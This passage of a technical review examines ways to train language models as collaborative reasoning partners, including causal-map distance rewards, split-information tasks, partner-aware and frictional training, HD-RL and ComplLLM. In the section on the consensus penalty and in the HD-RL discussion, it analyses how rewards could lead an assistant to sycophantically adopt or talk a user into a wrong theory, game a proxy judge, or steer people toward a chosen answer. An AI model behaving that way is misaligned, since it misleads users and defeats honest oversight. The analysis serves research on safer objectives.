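- Assistant's map: cold kitchen → weak rise → flat loaves

Both maps contain the arrow from weak rise to flat loaves. Turning the first map into the second takes one deletion and one addition, so the distance is 2.

The assistant suggests making a batch with the new flour and leaving the dough somewhere warm. If the dough rises, the baker deletes the arrow from the flour and adds one from the cold. If it stays flat, the assistant changes its map instead. Either result brings the distance to 0, as long as the cause is only the flour or only the cold.

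This measure weights every arrow equally, including arrows that don't affect what the baker should do. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore also reports the *structural intervention distance*, which measures whether a map correctly predicts the effects of an intervention, such as heating the kitchen.

Both papers compare a program's map with one known to be correct, so a program that moves closer to that map has learned something. Jain and Khurana would compare the assistant's map with the baker's, and both could be wrong. If the assistant's map moves closer to the baker's, the assistant may only have copied a mistake.

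### Why the penalty fails if taken literally

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the cold is to blame and a 40% chance that the flour is. A remedy that works earns 1 point. The test always finds the cause but delays the remedy by a day, which cuts the remedy's value to 0.9 points. The program subtracts λ₁ from the reward for each arrow still in dispute at the end of a conversation. The table gives the average reward for three actions the assistant could take in the first conversation.

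| | λ₁ = 0 | λ₁ = 0.1 | λ₁ = 0.2 | λ₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the baker's map | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Talk the baker into its own map | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Suggest the test | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Without the penalty, suggesting the test is clearly best. With a penalty of 0.2 per arrow, the assistant does better by persuading the baker, even though it will be wrong two times in five. At 0.3, if the baker can't be persuaded, the assistant does better by sycophantically adopting the flour theory than by suggesting the test. The more a developer rewards shared beliefs, the less reason the assistant has to find out whose beliefs are right.

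There is a little evidence that this happens in practice. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) report in a footnote to *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* that rewarding models for consensus was counterproductive and often made the models' conclusions less correct. They give no figures, but the problem led them to leave consensus out of the training reward.

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same goal, sets three requirements for a "thought partner": it should understand the person, the person should understand it, and both should understand the world. In Jain and Khurana's formula, the distance terms cover the first two requirements, and only the task reward covers the third. That reward may arrive late or depend on much besides the diagnosis.

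Jain and Khurana list this problem among their open questions. Their first reply is that the assistant should keep its own hypotheses and respectfully contest the user's account when the evidence goes against it. This describes the right behaviour but doesn't change the formula, which still penalises every disputed arrow.

They also suggest rewarding "productive divergence", meaning disagreement that leads to a test neither party would have run alone. In the bakery example, with λ₁ at 0.2, any bonus above 0.1 would make the test the best choice again. But they give no formula for the bonus, and a fixed bonus would also reward an assistant that invented a disagreement to settle it.

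The value-of-information rule for clarifying questions suggests a better bonus: the amount by which a test improves the expected result. By that rule, the bakery test is worth 0.30 because it raises the expected result from 0.60 to 0.90, and a test of an invented disagreement is worth nothing. But the calculation needs trustworthy probabilities, and a developer who had them would have little need for the distance penalty. So the two replies are on the right track, but they don't yet give developers an objective they could safely train on.

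Jain and Khurana also suggest that the program instead measure how well each party predicts the other's answers to what-if questions, which avoids part of the problem. The assistant can predict perfectly while disagreeing. For example, it can predict that the baker expects the old flour to fix the loaves without expecting that itself. Rewarding accurate predictions would therefore encourage it to understand the baker's view without adopting it. Jain and Khurana also propose disturbing a shared map to see whether trust and decisions get worse, which would show whether any of these measures matters.

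### Training worlds that split the evidence

Jain and Khurana want the assistant and user to reason in a loop that begins with a discrepancy. For example, a batch made with the new flour rises normally, which the baker's map does not predict. The assistant offers the cold as a hypothesis, and the two agree on the warm-dough test. The result changes one of their maps, and the baker acts on the revised map by moving the dough next to the oven. If the next batch is still flat, the loop starts again.

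Ordinary training conversations contain few complete loops, so Jain and Khurana propose simulated "playworlds" that would make such loops necessary. In these *split-information tasks*, each party would have a partial and biased view of the same process, and neither could succeed without the other's evidence. In a bakery world, one party might see the deliveries and the dough, and the other the temperature readings. Language models could play both parties, starting from different maps.

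The world would also label moves such as noticing a mismatch or proposing a cause separately from moves that merely carry out a plan, so that training could reward the first kind. Early levels would have one problem with one cause, while later levels would last for simulated weeks and involve people who want different things.

The loop needs a record that survives the conversation, because a language model by itself keeps nothing beyond the text it is given. Jain and Khurana propose that both parties share an editable causal map. The language model would turn what people say into proposed edits. A simpler program would check the edits for consistency, work out what the map predicts in what-if cases, and store the reason for each change. A second store would hold past episodes, so that the assistant would suggest the cold as a possible cause sooner next winter.

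All of this is still a proposal. Nobody seems to have built a training world in which the parties revise causal maps, or trained a model on the formula. But several groups have built parts of the programme, mostly with models rather than people as partners.

### A reward tied to the right answer

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) have come closest to building a working split-information world in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Two to four copies of a model must choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1, and the best option has the highest total. Each copy sees only some of the ratings. In some versions, the ratings that all the copies can see favour a wrong option, and the copies can identify the right one only by pooling their private ratings.

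Because the table is so simple, a program can compute exactly how probable each option is, given what a copy has seen and heard. Chen and colleagues add up how surprising the right answer would be to each copy:

team surprisal = − Σᵢ log₂ *P*(right option | what copy *i* knows)

The speaker's reward for a message is the amount by which it lowers this total, so repeating what everyone knows gets no reward. If one rating raises the probability that two listeners each assign to the right option from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits.

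This reward avoids the flaw in the distance penalty. Suppose two copies both give the right option a probability of 10%. They agree perfectly, so the distance between them is 0, but their combined surprisal is 6.6 bits. If one of them moves to 50%, they no longer agree, but their combined surprisal falls to 4.3 bits. The program can reward that move because it knows the right answer, which nobody would know in a real bakery.

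Further rules close some loopholes. A rating earns a positive reward only if it is correct and the speaker had seen or heard it, so a made-up rating is penalized even if it happens to be correct. A true rating that temporarily points toward the wrong choice incurs only the small penalty that applies to every statement. A request for a rating earns what a truthful answer would be worth. Each copy also privately names its choice and adds up the totals, and it earns more if these fit the information it has received.

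Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven other collaborative tasks. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, including a version they rewarded only for the team's final choice.

| Score out of 100 | Untrained | Final choice only | Information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (decisions that depend on private facts) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| SILO-BENCH (calculations on divided data) | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
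| SplitQA (questions that need two documents) | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

The HiddenBench result is encouraging because the task uses ordinary language rather than a table of ratings. Some of the other gains are within the variation between runs, but all three models did better than their untrained versions on every task. The trained models also shared more of their private facts and ignored their partners less often (in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%), though an AI-based count of cases of withheld information barely changed.

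Every partner was a model, and the facts were fixed from the start. The copies had to exchange evidence, but they never had to propose a cause or design a test to get evidence that none of them had.

### A split-information game with human partners

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested their trained models with people. In the task, two players sit on opposite sides of a table and must sort objects into bins. Each has only some of the clues, such as "these two objects go in the same bin", and can reach only part of the table.

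The researchers trained models to imitate 1,000 solutions from a planning program. Some versions could both offer clues and ask for them, some could do only one, and one could not communicate. During play, a checking program rejected moves that broke the rules or contradicted the clues the model had. Thirty people played 12 games each, three with each version.

| The model could | Games won | Steps per game |
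|---|---|---|
| Offer and ask | 92.2% | 19.0 |
| Ask only | 87.8% | 19.1 |
| Offer only | 77.8% | 22.1 |
| Neither | 91.1% | 18.8 |

The silent model did about as well as the one that could both offer and ask, because it kept trying placements until one worked. It averaged 3.64 rejected attempts per game, compared with 1.92 for the model that talked. People found the silent model the most confusing and kept sending it messages it could not answer.

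The two models therefore look equally good on task reward alone, which is a reason to measure shared understanding separately. The result is also a warning about training worlds, because a model has little reason to communicate when it can easily rely on trial and error. Mistakes matter little in this game, where a wrong placement uses up one step, but a wrong diagnosis may set a patient back months.

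### Training an assistant to weigh a partner's suggestions

Sharing evidence is useful only if the listener can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Nath and Krishnaswamy call a model that can do this "partner-aware". They illustrate the problem with a logic puzzle, the Wason card task. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the players must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over U and 9, because an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 8 could break it.

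Suppose the model plans to turn over the U card, and its partner suggests turning over the 8 as well. A model that goes along with its partner turns over U and 8, while a partner-aware model rejects the suggestion, thinks again and chooses U and 9.

Nath and Krishnaswamy's method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), maximises

*J* = E[task reward] − *a* KL(π ‖ π₀) − *b* KL(π ‖ π′)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and *a* and *b* are weights. π gives the probabilities of the model's replies after it has read the suggestion, and π′ gives them after it has read the same suggestion with a warning that the suggestion will definitely not help. π₀ gives the probabilities for a reference model, which keeps the training from drifting too far.

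If the model answers "U and 8" only because its partner did, the warning makes that reply much less probable and the last penalty is large. "U and 9" follows from the rule, so the warning should barely change its probability. The model therefore learns to give replies that it would still give if it disregarded its partner's views. This adds little computation, because the program scores the existing reply under the second prompt instead of generating a new one.

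The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the card task and on the Weights Task, in which a group uses a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. GPT-4o generated the conversations for the initial training by playing both roles. In the tests, the trained models held 100 conversations on each task with a fixed GPT-4o partner that made suggestions.

| Training method | Weights Task (correct shared conclusions, out of 37) | Card task: accuracy | Card task: new kinds of solution considered |
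|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
| IPO (a relative of DPO) | 7.64 | 0.78 | 2.87 |
| PPO (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 7.37 | 0.81 | 2.94 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 | 3.35 |

ICR did best on every measure, by a wide margin on the Weights Task. An AI judge had to infer the models' choices from these conversations, but ICR also did best in a version without dialogue, where the program could score the choices exactly. There it scored 10.87 on the Weights Task, against 7.81 for the next best method, and 0.85 against 0.79 on the cards. The advantage therefore can't come entirely from how the judge interpreted the conversations.

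The last column counts the different solutions that came up in the conversation. Nath and Krishnaswamy treat it as a measure of common ground, but a group could score well on it without agreeing on anything. The scores also combine the effects of good and bad suggestions, so they do not directly measure how often the model accepted the good ones and resisted the bad ones.

The method suits puzzles where the model can check a suggestion by thinking it through. It suits split-information tasks less well. When the baker says that the flour changed last week, the assistant can't work this out from what it knows and has to take the baker's word for it. Its reply should therefore change if it is warned that the baker's remarks are worthless, but the last penalty discourages replies that would change. Even in the card task, a weight *b* of 1.0 was too high and worked less well than 0.2. Nath and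 Krishnaswamy leave human suggestions and more varied partners to future work.

### Training an assistant to make people stop and think

In earlier work from the same laboratory, *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to introduce *friction*, a question or objection that slows people down so that they reconsider. In the Weights Task, for example, one person might assume that two blocks weigh the same although another has just seen the scale tip. A good intervention would ask what the scale did, without giving the answer.

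Their framework starts from a game between two players. The first describes the conflict of beliefs in the group, and the second writes an intervention to address it. The second player tries to maximise the probability that an expert would prefer the intervention to leaving the conflict alone, and the first tries to minimise it. The first player therefore looks for conflicts that a generic remark would not settle. Penalties keep both players close to a reference model.

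Nath and colleagues show mathematically that a single model can learn this from pairs of better and worse interventions, by minimising

loss = (1 − β(Δ + Δ′))²

Δ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more strongly the model favours the better intervention over the worse one than the reference model does, when both models are given the description of the conflict. Δ′ is the same quantity when they are given only the conversation. The loss is lowest when β(Δ + Δ′) equals 1, where β is a constant, so training strengthens the model's preference for the better intervention up to that point.

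Real groups provided few examples to learn from. DeliData, a collection of 500 group conversations about the card task, contains only about 3.5 probing remarks per group. GPT-4o therefore described the conflicts, wrote interventions and scored them, producing 68,618 training pairs for the card task and 56,698 from simulated conversations about the blocks.

GPT-4o was also the main judge. The table shows how often it chose each trained model's intervention over one from their shared starting model.

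| Training method | Card task | Weights Task, real conversations | Weights Task, simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.9% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| IPO | 70.1% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| DPO | 70.8% | 89.0% | 82.9% |
| Frictional training | 75.7% | 90.9% | 91.5% |

The frictional model ranked first each time, though its lead over DPO in the real conversations is within the margin of error. A separate reward model also preferred it to DPO in 73% to 76% of comparisons. Neither judge is independent, because GPT-4o wrote the training interventions and the reward model was trained on GPT-4o's scores. Two people checked a sample of 50 pairs from each task and their choices supported GPT-4o's ranking, but this check covered the quality of the training data, not the trained model.

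More importantly, nobody replied to the interventions. The judge read each one at the point where it would have entered the conversation, and the conversation stopped there. The results show that the model learned to write questions that GPT-4o rates as thought-provoking, but they don't show that those questions would make people reconsider. Nath and colleagues leave tests with real groups to future work. They also leave open when the model should speak, and warn that too much friction could stop a group from making progress. They suggest, as one safeguard, allowing interruptions only when the task is at risk of failing.

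### People and models working on the same map

Some researchers have instead built the shared, editable record and tried it with people, without training a model to use it. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that draws a graph of the user's reasoning during the conversation. If someone usually wants a cheap hotel but would pay more for one with verified reviews, the graph shows how one preference depends on the other, whereas an ordinary list would store two conflicting wishes.

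The user can edit the graph, and the assistant checks its answers against it. The system makes small changes by itself and asks for approval before large ones. It asks at most one question about the graph per turn, choosing the link that is most uncertain, central or poorly supported. It stores its proposals separately from what the user has confirmed. This is a practical way to keep two sets of beliefs apart, as Jain and Khurana want, so that the assistant's guess does not silently become the user's opinion.

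Twelve people tried both this system and an ordinary chat assistant. With the graph, they found it easier to locate and revise particular steps in their reasoning, and they reported more trust and control. These are useful signs, but the study is small, and more trust doesn't mean the plans were better. The graph also mostly records people's reasons for wanting something, rather than the causes of an outcome such as a flat loaf.

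*CausalChat* (2024) is closer to that kind of problem. People use it to check and refine a causal map with GPT-4's help. In a small study, participants rated their confidence at 4.2 with a simplified version of the tool, compared with 3.3 with the language model's text alone and 2.5 with only a statistical score. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the maps are also more accurate, which these ratings don't measure.

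Nobody seems to have run the more informative experiment, in which people and a model build a causal map together and researchers check it against causes they already know. The best evidence on what each might contribute comes from a study in which they worked separately. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students from various fields and 25 language models to explain which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. Each produced a causal theory and predictions, saw the patterns in the data, and could then revise the theory.

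The models predicted at least as well as the average human participant on most of the tasks, and they were more likely to revise their theories to fit new evidence. The participants revised theirs more selectively, depending on how wrong their predictions had been. But the participants' ideas varied more, so combining their predictions helped more. On the main patterns for racial inequality, the participants' combined predictions scored 0.58 and the models' scored 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

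The models' theories also contained more causal paths and more hidden variables, but this extra complexity was not associated with better predictions. Independent raters who didn't know where each theory came from still judged the models' theories to be of higher quality. A reward based on how good a causal map looks to a reader could therefore encourage models to add arrows that explain nothing.

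## Rewarding explanations by the decisions people then make

A developer can judge an explanation by what people decide after reading it, rather than by whether it looks good. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn those decisions into a reward in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HD-RL, trains a model to write explanations that make readers more likely to decide correctly.

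In the main task, readers judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each one, then wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary. Each explanation was a list of two to six hints, each beginning "Look for". The hints never stated a verdict, because the researchers wanted readers to decide for themselves instead of deferring to the AI.

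### How HD-RL turns decisions into a reward

The researchers began by collecting decisions. Three commercial models wrote hints for 2,712 of the posts, and the researchers kept the two most different lists for each post. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid visitors to a research website made 21,263 decisions, about four for each list. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They tended to answer "human", so they were right about 61.2% of the posts by people and 41.2% of the posts by AI.

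The second step was to fit a *human decision model*, which predicts what people will decide after reading an explanation. A frozen copy of the language model Qwen 3.6 processes the post and the hints. Five small neural networks each use its internal state to estimate the probability that a reader will answer "AI", and the program averages their estimates. Only these small networks are trained on the human data, because 21,263 decisions are too few to retrain a language model safely. Predicting a decision is simpler than simulating a user, which requires writing the person's next message.

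The researchers tested the human decision model on posts it had not seen. When given two lists of hints for the same post, it picked the list that had helped people more in 64.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is modest, but each list had only about four decisions, so much of the difference between two lists was luck that no model could predict. Without the hints, the model's prediction error (log loss) rose from 0.57 to 0.67, close to the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%.

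The third step was to train the explainer, another copy of Qwen 3.6. If *q* is the predicted probability that a reader will decide correctly, the reward for a list of hints is

*r* = log *q*

and the training maximises

*J* = E[ log *q* − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − γ × length ]

As before, the KL term keeps the model π close to its starting point π₀. The length penalty γ is 0.001 per token, so a 100-token list loses 0.1. Training uses GRPO, with eight lists for each post.

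In one of the AI-written posts, someone starting a new job is "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could describe this phrase as a neatly balanced emotional contrast, or as informal, emotional language. Suppose 65% of readers would answer "AI" after the hint about balance and 37% after the hint about informality. (Shu and colleagues' original readers were right about AI-written posts at almost exactly these rates when the hints suggested an AI or a human author.)

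| Hint | Readers who answer "AI" | Reward if an AI wrote the post | Reward if a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced contrast | 65% | log 0.65 = −0.43 | log 0.35 = −1.05 |
| Informal language | 37% | log 0.37 = −0.99 | log 0.63 = −0.46 |

An AI did write the post, so training makes the hint about balance more likely. The training program has a record of who wrote each post, but the explainer can't see it. To get a high reward, the explainer has to work out the answer and then choose hints that lead readers to it.

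The logarithm also favors cautious explanations. Suppose bold hints lead 90% of readers to the right answer on 60 of 100 posts but only 10% on the other 40, while vague hints lead 50% to the right answer on every post. Readers would be right 58% of the time with bold hints and 50% with vague ones, yet the vague hints would get the higher average reward (−0.69 versus −0.98). Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward differs from accuracy in this way and leave comparing the two to future work.

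### The experiment with 1,277 people

In the final test, 1,277 visitors made 14,789 decisions about 678 posts not used in training. The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of seven conditions. One group saw no hints, and the others saw hints from different versions of the same Qwen model. The percentages in the table are statistical estimates that account for differences in people's skill and posts' difficulty.

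| Source of the hints | Correct decisions | Posts by people | Posts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Untrained model, shown helpful and misleading examples | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Preference training | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Reward from synthetic decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
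| HD-RL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

HD-RL beat the best alternative by 8.6 points (95% confidence intervals of 62.2 to 65.3 and 53.5 to 56.8, respectively). Most of the advantage came from AI-written posts, which readers got wrong more than half the time with every other kind of hint.

The preference-trained model shows that people's liking for an explanation has little to do with its usefulness. Shu and colleagues trained it on 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations. In a separate check, people preferred its hints to those of the commercial models 62.2% of the time, but its readers were right only 54.0% of the time. In the training data, when two explanations of an AI-written post disagreed about whether an AI wrote it, people chose the one that pointed to an AI just 50.8% of the time, so their preferences gave almost no information about which explanation was right. People did somewhat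 favour longer explanations.

Rewarding the model's own accuracy failed for a different reason. That model learned to identify the author 85.6% of the time, but its reward did not depend on whether its hints helped a reader.

The comparison is weaker because the website did not offer all seven conditions at the same time, so some of the differences could reflect who visited when. Group sizes also ranged from 38 to 350 people. HD-RL and its two closest competitors had the largest groups, with more than 300 people each, so small samples can't explain the gap between HD-RL and the other two. A change in who visited could explain it, but only if the change was large.

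A second task makes that less likely. The researchers repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking readers whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They collected 11,615 decisions to fit a new human decision model and tested the result on 480 people. Readers were right 61.7% of the time with HD-RL's hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model shown examples, and 50.7% with no hints. This experiment left out the other training methods, so it shows that HD-RL can work on another subject but not that it beats other rewards there.

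### Why synthetic decisions were a poor substitute

Collecting human decisions is the slow part of HD-RL, so the researchers tried replacing them. They had Qwen 3.6 play the participants and make 21,263 decisions using the same kinds of posts and hints. The rest of the training was the same.

The stand-in was right 76.4% of the time, whereas people had been right 51.3% of the time. Shu and colleagues suspect this is because a language model can already recognise much AI writing. If so, it relies on the hints less than people do and can ignore a misleading one. Suppose it is right 95% of the time with a good hint and 93% with a bad one. The rewards would then differ by only 0.02, compared with 0.56 for the human readers in the earlier example. So small a difference would provide little training signal, and that signal would favour hints that help a reader who hardly needs them.

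For one AI-written post, from a student struggling to build a computer processor for a class, the explanation from the model trained on synthetic decisions highlighted "emotional vulnerability", which suggests a human author. The explanation from HD-RL's model highlighted "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals". An AI judge rated 81.4% of HD-RL's explanations of AI-written posts as pointing to an AI author, compared with fewer than 40% for each of the other versions.

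Suh and colleagues' role-playing users were too cooperative to pass for real people, and this stand-in was too competent.

Even a model fitted to real decisions becomes less reliable once an explainer trains against it. The human decision model predicted that HD-RL's readers would be right 71.2% of the time, but they were right 63.7% of the time (before the statistical adjustment). For the version trained on synthetic decisions, it predicted 55.1%, which was exactly right. HD-RL's predicted advantage was therefore 16.1 points, but its real advantage was 8.6. The explainer had apparently learned some wording that raised the model's predictions more than it helped people. A developer who trained for longer would probably need to collect new decisions during training.

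### Whether the hints are a verdict in disguise

Although HD-RL's hints never name the author, their wording can reveal the answer. The two hints about being "pumped but pretty nervous too" differ mainly in how they describe those words. In the examples that Shu and colleagues print, HD-RL lists hedging as a feature of both an AI-written post and a person's post, alongside "balanced contrast" and "neatly organized requests" in the AI's and "imperfect wording" in the person's. A reader could get the answer from these adjectives without learning how hedging differs between people and machines.

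Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to measure this. They define the *independent value* of an explanation as what an ideal reader could gain from the explanation alone, without seeing the case it is about:

independent value = best average score with the explanation alone − best average score with no information

Four common kinds of explanation of chest X-rays had an independent value far below the value of the full information about the patient, so they were poor substitutes for the case itself. An explanation that works as a verdict would have a high independent value, because the reader could decide well from it without looking at the case.

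HD-RL's hints seem to be of that kind. The AI judge that classified them saw only the hints, including any words they quoted, and not the posts. It had a list of words that tend to suggest an AI author, such as "polished" and "symmetrical", and another of words that suggest a person, such as "typo" and "slang". It correctly identified the author of 81.4% of the AI-written posts and of most posts by people. Human readers, who had both the hints and the post, correctly identified the author of 60.8% of the AI-written posts. Much of the answer is therefore in the hints' wording for anyone who knows what to look for, but people picked up only part of it.

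Some hints offer evidence that readers can check. In a post by a business graduate, HD-RL's model pointed out the slip "and there any", a kind of mistake that people often make and AI seldom does. Nobody has measured how much of the gain came from such hints. Showing people the hints without the post would help measure this, as would adding a group that sees only the model's verdict.

GPT-5.4 wrote all the AI posts, following a single set of instructions that included avoiding lists of three. Even readers who learned the genuine cues in those posts might therefore do worse with posts by another model.

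### Readers with hints against the model alone

HD-RL did not achieve complementarity. Its readers were right 63.8% of the time, while the model that Shu and colleagues trained for its own accuracy was right 85.6% of the time by itself.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a formula that helps to locate the loss. If *H* is what the person knows and *A* is what the AI contributes, then

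benefit of the AI = [ *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*) ] − behavioural penalty

Here *v* is the value of information to someone who uses it perfectly. The bracketed term is therefore the value the AI could add to what the person already knows, and the behavioural penalty is the value the person loses by using the information imperfectly.

People without hints were right 50.2% of the time, so someone who always followed the model with 85.6% accuracy would gain about 35 points. Readers of HD-RL's hints gained about 14, which is about 21 points short of that. Readers of the 85.6% model's own hints gained only 4.5 points, so HD-RL reduced the shortfall. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, though both started from the same Qwen model.

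People also had little to contribute in this task, because they saw the same post as the model and did no better than chance without help. So the reason to consult them is something other than accuracy, such as wanting a person to make the decision before anyone accuses a student of cheating.

Training on human behaviour can do better than this. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, on decisions about patients. Reinforcement learning chose which kind of AI support each person got for each decision. People made more accurate decisions this way than when the AI always gave a recommendation and an explanation, and in many cases they achieved complementarity. That system adapted its form of support to the person, whereas HD-RL writes one explanation for everybody.

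### What a one-way explanation can show about joint reasoning

HD-RL's readers could not ask what a hint meant, object to it or tell the model something it had missed. Their accuracy at spotting AI writing also did not rise detectably with practice across the seven conditions. A good hint in HD-RL only has to lead the reader to the right answer to one question, whereas Lev's remark about Ty's vocabulary was meant to change how Dr. Di understood the problem, so that she could test the idea and use it again with other pupils.

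HD-RL contributes a reward that depends on people's decisions, and evidence that such a reward can work with a practical amount of human data. A conversation-level reward could in principle use the same idea by predicting what the person will decide at the end. But the human decision model would have to work on conversations that differ from person to person, and collecting a whole conversation takes much longer than collecting a click on "AI" or "human".

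Like the calibration rewards, HD-RL needs a known right answer. The training program supplies that answer, so a developer could just as easily supply a wrong one and train the model to steer people towards it.

### Rewarding only what a recommendation lacks

In many decisions, an explanation is most useful when it adds new information. A doctor who already has an AI's reading of an X-ray gains little from a second system that reports the same shadow on the lung. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to look for information that an existing recommendation has missed.

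Repetition can also do harm. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before any tests, and one blood test raises it to 80%. The doctor sees the result, and an AI reports 80% based on the same result. If the doctor treats the AI's opinion as new evidence, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1 and the doctor's estimate rises to 94%, although nobody has learned anything new. Amin and colleagues call this error *correlation neglect*. They prove that, in their model, a weak AI can worsen the decisions of a person who makes this error if its evidence partly overlaps with that person's. If the overlap is high, assisting the person is never the best option, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

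The *complementary value* of a piece of information is how much it could improve decisions beyond what the existing recommendation already makes possible:

complementary value = best average result with the recommendation and the information − best average result with the recommendation alone

The idea comes from an earlier framework, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). A developer can also use the measure in reverse, treating the AI's prediction as the existing recommendation and calculating what people's judgements would add to it. This would show whether consulting them is worthwhile.

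An example with invented numbers shows why information can be useful yet have no complementary value. A vision model reads chest X-rays and gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of a heart problem, and 40 of them do have one. With this recommendation alone, the best decision is to say "no problem" every time, which is correct for 60 patients. The table shows the results when someone also reads the radiologists' written reports.

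| Finding in the report | Patients with the finding | Of these, patients with a heart problem | Best decision for them | Correct decisions out of 100 | Complementary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 20 | 13 | Problem | 66 | 6 points |
| Enlarged heart | 30 | 13 | No problem | 60 | 0 |

Mentioning fluid changes the decision for 20 patients, and 13 of those decisions are now correct, up from seven. Mentioning an enlarged heart changes no decisions. It may be a strong warning sign in general, but it is visible in the image and the vision model's 40% already accounts for it.

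### How ComplLLM learns to find missing information

Guo and colleagues first have a language model, Qwen3-8B, read the documents and list the findings they mention. A regression (a statistical model of how several factors jointly predict an outcome) then estimates how likely the outcome is, given any set of findings and the recommendation. Qwen3-8B learns from examples of complementary findings with written reasons, and then trains with GRPO on this reward:

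reward = ( *U*(findings, recommendation) − *U*(recommendation) ) / α

*U* is the score of the best decision the regression allows, and α scales the reward by the gain from the findings the examples identified as complementary. A finding that isn't in the document gets no reward, which discourages the model from inventing findings. When there is nothing to add, the model gets the full reward of 1 for an empty list, so it also learns when to list no findings.

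To check that this works, the researchers hid two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, from an artificial recommender. They then tested whether each method reported the missing findings for the right patients. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ComplLLM scored 0.67 and the best alternative 0.42.

In the real version of the X-ray task, the vision model identified heart problems correctly 81.9% of the time. A statistical model that combined its recommendations with ComplLLM's findings from the radiologists' reports reached 83.9%. Accuracy was 83.1% with findings from HypotheSAE, a rival method that looks for predictive findings but ignores the vision model's recommendations, and 82.5% with findings from the same Qwen model without ComplLLM's training. The gains are small, partly because the images already contain much of what radiologists write down.

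The finding that added most was the absence of a collapsed lung, worth about half a point. Neither of the two physicians who reviewed some of the cases strongly associated a collapsed lung with heart problems. A likely explanation is that radiologists mention its absence more often for some kinds of patient than for others. Such a finding helps predict the outcome in one hospital's records, but it isn't a cause and has no obvious place on a causal map. Complementary value measures only prediction, so rewarding it would not by itself teach an assistant to build a causal explanation.

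The physicians, a cardiologist and an internist, reviewed six cases between them and said most of the findings fitted their medical knowledge. The cardiologist noticed that the model had missed one patient's history of heart trouble, and the internist thought that in one case the findings agreed with the prediction but added nothing to it. Both thought the tool could be useful for listing the evidence for and against a diagnosis, as doctors already do. The cardiologist thought it could also help emergency doctors and general internists, who have less training in cardiology. The interviews gathered only these two physicians' opinions and did not test whether either diagnosed better with the tool.

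### The content-moderation study

Guo and colleagues measured people's decisions in a preregistered experiment on content moderation. They asked 232 people in the United States to judge whether the last reply in a conversation with a language model was toxic. The correct answer was the majority verdict of a large group of earlier raters. Participants always saw the conversation and an existing recommendation, which was the label from one demographic group of those raters.

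Each participant judged seven conversations in each of four conditions, in random order, and earned a bonus of 10 cents for every correct answer.

| What participants also saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% |
| Findings from HypotheSAE | 48.0% |
| An AI's verdict, toxic or not toxic | 48.2% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

ComplLLM's findings raised accuracy by 11 points, and the advantage held wherever they came in the order. Some findings, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", are close to verdicts. But a plain verdict did not help at all, so the findings must have done more than convey one. Replacing HD-RL's hints with a bare verdict might likewise leave readers far below the model's own accuracy, because people may ignore the verdict.

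The design does not show that complementarity made the findings useful. ComplLLM's findings came with a quotation from the conversation and a sentence of explanation, while HypotheSAE's were only descriptions of features, so some of the 11 points may come from the fuller presentation. A fairer comparison would present both kinds of finding the same way.

The benefit also varied a lot between people. The estimated average effect was 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.46 between participants. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, about one person in six gained nothing or did worse.

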